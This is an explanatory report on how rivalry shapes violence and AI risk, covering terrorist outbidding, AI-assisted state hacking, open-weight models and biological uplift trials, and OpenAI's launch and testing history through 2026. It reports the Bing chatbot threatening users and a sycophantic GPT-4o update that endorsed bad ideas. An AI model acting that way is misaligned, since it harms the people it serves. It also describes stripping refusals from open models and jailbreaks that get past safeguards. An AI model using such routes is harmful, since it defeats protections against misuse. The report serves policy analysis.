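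By their estimate, competition from Hamas made Fatah 34% more violent. Competition from Fatah made Hamas 4% less violent between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was much more popular, but more violent afterwards. Fatah's attacks shifted public opinion more than Hamas's did, so Hamas had less reason to enter a contest it was likely to lose. In the model, if Fatah were keener to win, both sides would be less violent, because Hamas would partly give up and Fatah would then have less need to attack. In the race models of Stafford and his co-authors, the weaker competitor likewise takes its chance only when it has a real prospect of winning.

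If competition can raise or lower violence, an average effect near zero worldwide doesn't refute outbidding, since opposite effects may cancel out. But a theory that fits any correlation risks being impossible to disprove. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco therefore compared their model with one in which the groups don't compete for popularity and another in which they respond tit for tat. They found that the outbidding model fitted the Palestinian data better than either alternative, but they don't claim that it accounts for all the violence.

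Their paper also discusses a finding by Sara Polo and Blair Welsh that seems to conflict with Conrad and Greene's. In civil wars where rebel groups attacked one another more often, a smaller share of their attacks fell on civilian targets. Conrad and Greene measured competition by counting the groups in a country, while Polo and Welsh counted attacks between groups. Neither measure is ideal, because some groups in the same country cooperate, and others compete without fighting. To give researchers a better measure, *Introducing ViNSAR* (Conrad et al., 2023) compiles records of competitive behaviour among nearly 500 armed groups in Africa and Asia between 1990 and 2015.

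For now, outbidding convincingly explains particular conflicts, such as the one between Hamas and Fatah, but it poorly predicts how much terrorism a country will suffer when a new group appears.

### Attackers who imitate or try to outdo others

A lone attacker has no organisation to promote, but may want personal fame. In a 2016 study, the criminologist Adam Lankford found that mass shooters who had openly sought fame killed and wounded more people than other mass shooters did. This would make sense if they thought a higher death toll would bring more attention, although people who crave fame may also plan more carefully for other reasons.

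The competition is sometimes explicit. Users of some extremist websites rank attackers by the number of people they killed, like players in a game. In 2022 a white supremacist who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, broadcast the attack live. He had copied much of his written statement from the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The copying shows that the earlier attack influenced him, but it doesn't prove that he wanted to surpass it or that he wouldn't have attacked without it. His ideology alone could have motivated him.

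Researchers have tried to measure imitation by checking whether attacks cluster in time. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with guns in the United States led to about 0.3 more, and that the risk stayed higher for an average of 13 days. Lankford and Sara Tomek analysed killings from 2006 to 2013 and concluded in 2018 that the clusters could have arisen by chance. Both studies included many killings with no political aim, and their methods would miss an attacker who spent years studying a predecessor. There is good evidence that some terrorists copy others, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

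### Violence against AI companies

In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a man from Texas. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that he had checked into a hotel in the city four days before the attack. Investigators later looked for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, because they thought she might have been an accomplice. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged in court about the accused man's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

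An attack on the head of an AI company isn't by itself evidence that the AI race led to violence. To show that it did, a court would need to establish what the attacker believed about the race and whether that belief led him to act. He might instead have hated Altman personally, objected to AI for reasons unrelated to competition, or been too ill to have a settled motive. These explanations can also overlap.

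Even if an attacker clearly confessed, the mechanism would differ from the ones that drive states and armed groups. Someone who attacks an AI company because its race with other companies frightens them has a grievance about the rivalry but isn't competing with anyone. If they used violence to force a change in policy, the attack would fit the usual meaning of terrorism.

People who march outside an AI company's office, sign an open letter, sue the company or campaign for a ban may have the same fear as an attacker. But they act lawfully, and sharing a belief doesn't make them responsible for a firebomb. The belief also doesn't help much in predicting violence, since many people worry about an AI race and very few attack anyone.

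### Would AI make deniable attacks more attractive?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI-assisted attacks are hard to trace, which could encourage a state to carry one out if it thinks the victim won't identify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from attacking a rival's power grid and lose 40 if the rival retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the attack's expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, and the government holds back. If AI cuts that chance to 20%, the expected value is 10 − 8 = 2, and the government may go ahead. The expected value is positive whenever the chance of retaliation is below 25%.

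AI could help a sponsor hide its role by replacing human accomplices. In the Mumbai case, the best evidence against the ISI officer came from an accomplice who was caught and talked. An AI system that finds targets and breaks into computers leaves fewer people who could later testify. But the 2025 crisis suggests that hiding the evidence may not prevent retaliation. If a state punishes its main rival on suspicion, better concealment does little to protect the sponsor. However, a rival that expects to be blamed whatever it does has less reason to restrain itself or its militants.

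Two cases from 2025 offer early evidence about hacking by states. In November, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. This supports the idea that AI can reduce the number of accomplices an attacker needs. But because the hackers used a commercial service, Anthropic could detect the campaign, study their activity and close their accounts.

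In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used an AI model to write its commands while the software was running on a victim's machine. It used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through Hugging Face's online service. The team still linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence. Hackers who ran such a model on their own computers would leave no record with an outside company.

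In both cases, investigators named a suspected state despite the use of AI. The two cases do not show that such operations are usually traced, because an operation that nobody traced would not appear in a public report about a state's hackers. AI systems have also become much better at hacking since then. The Chinese group was spying and the Russian-linked software collected information and documents, so neither operation was terrorism. They show that states use AI for secret operations, but not that AI has made any state more willing to harm civilians.

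States may also hold back because they fear escalation, even if they don't expect to be detected. *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a doctoral thesis on hacking without AI, suggests that this fear may keep rivals from launching serious cyberattacks on each other. Secrecy would reduce the fear only if the attacker was confident the victim wouldn't guess who was responsible.

The 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face makes it harder to guess who is behind an attack. A government that finds an AI agent inside its power grid may now have to consider that nobody ordered the attack. A hostile state could use this as an excuse for an attack it did order, and an innocent state might struggle to convince its rival that nobody had ordered one.

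## Open-weight AI models and access for terrorists

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. One example is Qwen, which the Russian-linked hackers used in 2025. Training such a model can cost many millions of dollars, but a company that is behind its competitors may still have good reasons to give it away. If terrorists then used the model to kill people, competition would be a source of their means but not their motive, much as it would have been if a Soviet weapons scientist had sold them samples from a freezer.

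### Why a company that is behind might give its model away

Suppose a leading company charges $10 for work that costs it $2 in computing. A competitor that charges $8 for slightly worse results will win few customers. If the competitor publishes its model's weights instead, any firm with enough computers can run the model and sell the same work for perhaps $3. The leader must then cut its price or lose everyone who can manage with slightly worse results. This leaves the leader with less profit to spend on its next model, while the competitor gives up little because few people were paying it.

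Programmers also build tools around a model they can use freely, which makes them more likely to choose its later versions. Open release can also help a company recruit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that publishing helped attract talented researchers and that secrecy would protect a company's lead only for a while. Publishing can also help Chinese developers reach foreign users, because a bank that would never send its data to China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers.

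A company that expects to lead has more to lose by releasing its model weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open release and pointed out that Meta did not make its money selling access to models. A year later, while spending heavily to build superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited safety, but the change also suited Meta's hopes of getting ahead of its competitors.

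### From DeepSeek to Ergo

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. Within two weeks Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, followed DeepSeek with Qwen3 in April and Kimi K2 in July.

Both governments gave reasons for supporting open models that July. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said such models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards.

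OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, in August 2025. Although Chinese open-weight releases had put pressure on OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman had postponed the model to run more safety tests because, he wrote, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

China continued to embrace open weights in 2026, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers thought this was narrowing the American lead in AI. In October the French company Mistral launched Large 4. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the model as a European answer to Chinese open models. Mistral said it wanted to give organisations "the power to own, customize, and control their AI" and stressed that it had trained the model in Europe.

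*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral planned to hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested the model. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, so it lost little by waiting, and the published version had better coding and cybersecurity skills than the one testers first received.

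Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and promised faster, cheaper coding (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presented it as a rival to Chinese models and to closed American ones. Amazon (2026) wrote in its announcement that customers had said open weights "put them in control of their AI". It also ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models on seven coding tests and compared its speed and cost with those of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

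Amazon also had a commercial reason. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon sells access to it through its cloud service and is preparing a faster version that runs on Amazon's own chips (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A company that rents out computers benefits when good models are cheap, whoever makes them. Amazon probably did not want to hurt the leading developers' profits, since it has invested billions of dollars in one of them, Anthropic.

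These are all public statements, which companies and governments word to please customers or voters. Some of them show that competition between countries was a useful argument for open models, but a private record showing that competition was the deciding reason for a release would be stronger evidence.

Companies now release powerful open-weight models. On Amazon's private software test, two of these models, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, completed 65% and 59% of tasks. GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation, completed 55%, and Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model, completed 85%.

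### Why safeguards come off and a release is final

When people use a model through a company's website, the company can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate software, and ban suspicious users. If someone downloads the weights, only the trained refusals remain, because that person can run the model without the screening software and has no account for the company to ban.

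People can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. A model learns to refuse through training, and more training can undo this for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that figure applies only to the unaltered model.

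Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. AISI's testers found a way around them in every system they examined. But getting around them is becoming harder. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. When testers report a weakness in a closed model, the company can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies that people already have.

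Developers can try to build a more lasting safeguard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on AI models of proteins. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities and spared others, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training.

### What governments found when they tested open models

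In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and used the results to do so. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it reflects how much work each developer had put into safeguards. Removing an American open-weight model's refusals would make it less safe too.

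The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

The gap matters because it gives defenders time. If a closed model becomes able to give real help with a biological attack, and its safeguards work, governments have until an open model catches up to prepare, for instance by tightening checks on who can buy dangerous materials. If competition shortens that period from ten months to four, they may not finish. However, AISI's recent comparison covers hacking, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

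### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, is the standard example of a terrorist group that tried to develop biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own buildings and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found that the anthrax members released from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a nearly harmless strain from an animal vaccine.

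This failure may have happened partly because the cult's scientists didn't realize their strain was weak. They may also have known this but been unable to get a more dangerous one. Better advice would help with the first problem but much less with the second.

The cult also lacked practical skill. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, stressed the difference between what people can learn from documents and tacit knowledge, which they gain only by doing the work. The cult did better with chemistry, where it had a capable chemist, but making a small amount of sarin didn't prepare it to run a factory. Its mass-production plant never worked as planned, and fear of the police disrupted the cult's work.

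AI might weaken some of these barriers more than others. Unlike a textbook, a modern AI model can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. AISI found in mid-2025 that models had begun to beat experts on questions of this kind. A chatbot might therefore have made up for some of the experience that Aum's members lacked, though it could not have supplied a dangerous strain or kept the police away.

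### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

METR (2026), an independent research organisation, recounts that by early 2025 one AI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial to test this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

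Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the screening software switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus. Three of these tasks formed the core of the process.

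Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Nine successes in total were too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect. The margin of error ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In a cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included the possibility of no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

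Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, questioned whether this result shows that practical skill is the main barrier, after reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that needed no practical skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as getting this step right, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. The new paper counted only 29 who had followed a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the practical part to 41%.

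Bad advice from the models therefore explained some of the failures. Rodriguez and her co-authors found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger benefit. But it might not, because people who planned badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory.

AI has helped beginners much more with biology problems solved on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

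In a British government study, AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan by 4.7. If 20% of people using only the internet had written one, about 54% of those using AI would have. The laboratory trial showed that a good plan is only part of the work.

Some biologists think officials rely too heavily on the difficulty of practical work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a beginner's inexperience offers weak protection. Automation could weaken it further. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run experiments. People still had to prepare its materials and deal with breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

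Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not produce a matching rise in attacks, because very few people want to start an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five. This is a judgement about an event with few precedents, so it should carry less weight than the trials.

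### Attackers who have used chatbots

Several attackers have consulted chatbots. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online, along with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called it terrorism, and according to court papers he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

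Investigators did not show that either attacker would have failed without AI. A search engine might have been enough, so the cases show only that attackers use AI, as other people do.

A company that hosts a model can see users' messages. After a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent content. It had not told the police. If the shooter had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the messages.

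Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article in MIT Technology Review on AI and biological weapons. Such questions may come from students, journalists or testers, so they are poor evidence of a plot. The article also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing controls sufficient.

The Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge attackers used a company's hosted service, and there is no confirmed case of a terrorist carrying out a biological attack with the help of an open-weight model. This is moderately reassuring, but private use of an open-weight model is harder to discover, so public cases will undercount it.

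### The case for openness and the reply

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them. A hospital's security team may want to search its own software for weaknesses without sending the code to another company, and a closed model may refuse to help because the request looks like hacking. Mistral makes this argument for Large 4. Researchers outside the big companies can also examine an open model's inner workings, repeat one another's experiments, and adapt the model to languages or diseases that large companies neglect. Some safety research, such as AISI's study of data filtering, depends on being able to retrain a model.

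Supporters of open-weight models also worry about concentrated power. If three companies control the best AI, those companies can raise prices, cut off a country or decide what everyone may ask. On this view, the risk of a few terrorists using a good model has to be weighed against the risk of a few companies or governments controlling all the good models. Zuckerberg also argued in 2024 that closing American models would mainly deprive smaller companies and universities, and would not keep the models from China, because its spies could steal them.

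Critics reply that the defence argument works better for software than for biology. If an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, engineers can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days. An attacker who uses a model to create a new disease can choose when to start and needs to succeed only once, while defenders need time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and persuade people to take it.

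Open-weight models also pose a lasting risk because developers can't recall them after release. In an example with invented numbers, if a released model gave each of ten people who want to cause an epidemic a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding each year, the risk would be about 1% in the first year and almost 10% over a decade, even if the model never improved. A company that hosted the same model could withdraw it after the first warning.

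Openness can still help defenders in biology, because many more people work on treatments than on weapons. But most of these defenders could use a hosted model, or apply for access to the sensitive parts of one. The case for publishing model weights therefore looks strong for most uses of AI and weak for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. People disagree partly about whether any open model already gives that much help, and the trials of 2025 can't answer that question for the models of late 2026.

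Refusing to publish open-weight models wouldn't protect against every attacker. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recommends nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state programme has its own experts and suppliers, so other governments mostly have to deter it.

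### What competition added

Scientists would publish some dangerous models even without an AI race. Specialised biological models are usually open-weight, according to AISI. They are smaller than general chatbots and easier to train and share. Academic researchers also commonly publish their tools so that others can check and use them. If one of these models helped an attacker, the cause would be scientific openness, perhaps combined with a mistaken belief that the model was safe.

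Competition better explains why large general models are free. Mistral needed 4,000 advanced chips for about two months to train Large 4, which few universities could afford. Companies spend this much because they expect to gain customers, influence or sales of something else. The clearest sign that a competitor changed a company's decision is that OpenAI released open weights for the first time in six years a few months after DeepSeek's success. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, which would profit from selling computing power even if Chinese companies released no models.

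The two kinds of openness can also combine when a scientist publishes a biological tool to advance research and a company publishes an AI agent to catch up with a competitor. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general AI agents can increasingly operate specialised biological tools that once required an expert.

Competition would create some of this danger even if every company kept its weights private, because it would still push developers to build more capable models quickly, and people would still find ways around the safeguards. Open release adds to the danger by letting anyone remove those safeguards permanently, on a computer that no company monitors.

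## OpenAI's founding and its product launches, 2015 to 2026

Concern about a competitor led to OpenAI's founding, and competition was also part of the reason it published open weights in 2025. Its founders feared advanced AI, especially in the hands of Google, which had bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. Many of their private emails became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI of betraying the organization's charitable mission.

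### Why people who feared AI set out to build it

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

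OpenAI's founders competed hard with DeepMind from the start. On the day OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also advised his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible for a company that wants to win, but the United States sped up an arms race by following the same rule with Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

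Musk gave a more personal account in court. He traced OpenAI to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). This testimony helped his case, so the emails deserve more weight, although the two sides chose many of those that became public. The emails are good evidence of what the founders believed about DeepMind, but not of what its leaders intended. The verdict doesn't settle the matter either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, CTV News reported.

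Some of the founders might have gone into AI even without a rival. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that a 1950 paper by Alan Turing first drew him to AI. By 2015 he wanted to start a company and hoped to make AI turn out slightly better than it would have without him. Curiosity and ambition explain why he wanted to work on AI better than they explain why the group needed a new organisation. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI to keep the technology from being "controlled by any one company or person".

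### One rival becomes several

OpenAI soon needed money to keep up. In July 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He told Musk that OpenAI had to produce the best results every year and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "another reason to change course". These messages come from a selection that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself, but they are consistent with its decision in 2019 to set up a profit-making arm, after it had begun as a nonprofit with no duty to investors.

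The founders also came to distrust each other. Musk wanted majority ownership and control of the new company. Sutskever replied in September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (Tech Emails). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The same fear led Sutskever and Brockman to oppose a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator". Musk answered that he'd had enough, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), and he left the board in February 2018.

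People who distrusted the leaders of an existing developer again responded by creating new ones. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a developer that took safety more seriously. Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

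### Is "better us than them" a good argument?

The argument for cautious people building powerful AI is that if somebody will build it regardless, staying out leaves the field to people who are less cautious. A careful developer can study the most capable models, which outsiders often can't do, and can show rivals that a safeguard is practical. Governments may also listen to such a developer more than to a critic with no product. Anthropic has defended its existence in roughly these terms, and it has published a good deal of safety research that other developers can use.

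Whether a newcomer's entry reduces the danger depends on how everyone else reacts. In a hypothetical example, an existing developer would run a 20% risk of disaster on its own, and a newcomer would run a 10% risk. Each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system can fail. If nobody speeds up, entry lowers the overall risk to 15%. If competition adds five percentage points to each developer's risk, the benefit disappears, and if it adds ten, the overall risk rises to 25%. The case for entry is weaker still if the loser's system can also fail, because independent risks of 20% and 10% give a 28% chance of at least one disaster even if nobody speeds up.

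Founders also have to judge their own caution, and nobody starts an AI company expecting to be the reckless one. If ten people each consider starting one, those who most overrate their own judgement are the most likely to go ahead, much as the most optimistic laboratory determines the outcome in the unilateralist's curse.

In his 2015 email, Altman named one company to beat, Google. By the end of 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies were all building large general models. The founders who feared a single winner had succeeded in preventing a monopoly, but the companies of founders who had hoped to avoid a race had become some of its main competitors. No one can know how careful Google would have stayed without competitors, but its conduct before and after ChatGPT is some evidence.

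### ChatGPT, Bing and Google's reversal

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google executives had repeatedly refused to let two of the company's researchers release it, saying it didn't meet company standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a profitable search business to protect, so it had little to lose by being cautious while nobody else offered such a product.

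OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had been preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, but worried that rivals would launch chatbots before it was ready, so they gave staff about two weeks to release an older model. In December the newspaper reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that an internal Google presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI.

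In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Google's lead in training AI models had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI a month later. The email became public only in 2024, through an antitrust case against Google. Because Scott wasn't writing for the public, the email is strong evidence that the rivalry influenced the investment.

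On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using an early version of GPT-4. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made it dance. Microsoft knew about some of the chatbot's faults. In November 2022 a user in an earlier trial in India had complained on the company's support forum about rude replies. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out the model without more training.

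Within days the chatbot threatened users who had published its hidden instructions and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model and limited users to five questions per session. Scott called the episode part of the learning process. The chatbot spread errors and upset some people, but nobody traced a serious injury to it.

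Microsoft would have wanted a better search engine even without the rivalry, since it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year. But that money would have to come mostly from Google, so profit and rivalry gave Microsoft the same incentive. The rivalry also affected safety. In an internal email reported by The New York Times, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later, because the first product to launch would win in the long run.

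Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. An ad for it contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that some employees had called Bard a "pathological liar" and that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision together and approved only a limited, experimental launch with added protections.

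Google held back a chatbot for well over a year, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Of these launches, this is the clearest case of a rival changing a developer's decision. ChatGPT had also shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, which would have made Google more willing to release one even if it had felt no threat to its business. But the risk Google accepted was mostly that Bard would give false answers and embarrass the company, and nobody involved seriously thought it might escape human control.

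### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish testing for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet the launch date. One person said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event.

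OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests had been sufficient but that the company would not do it that way again. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The company later published a rating of medium for GPT-4o, which met that requirement, but the Journal's sources said that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than the company's standards allowed.

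The reports rely mostly on anonymous witnesses, but if they are right, OpenAI set the launch date first and made the tests fit it. Google was the obvious rival, because the launch fell the day before Google's conference, and a company with no competitor would have had little reason to care about that timing. But a monopolist may also announce a launch date that it doesn't want to miss.

It is harder to connect the short testing of GPT-4o with harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model after a few days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company admitted that some expert testers had found the update's behaviour slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other results looked good. This decision was separate from the short testing and came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died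 by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google and that the chatbot had encouraged their son. OpenAI denies responsibility. The tests that staff described as rushed covered dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so more time for them might not have revealed how the model would respond to a vulnerable teenager.

### Shorter testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time, and one tester said that checks had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. METR, one of the outside groups that examined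 o3, wrote that it had relatively little time to do so.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be partly true, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that used to take a team weeks. But automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people usually discover by spending time with a model. No public investigation has linked the shorter tests of o3 to a serious accident, but the trend was worrying because testing time was shrinking while the models grew more capable.

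Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

The revised rules faced their hardest test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. At that level, the company was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls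 that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework did not describe these measures.

OpenAI moved from suspicion to release in under four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident involving Hugging Face | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused work on the model that lacked stricter controls |
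| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow within days |

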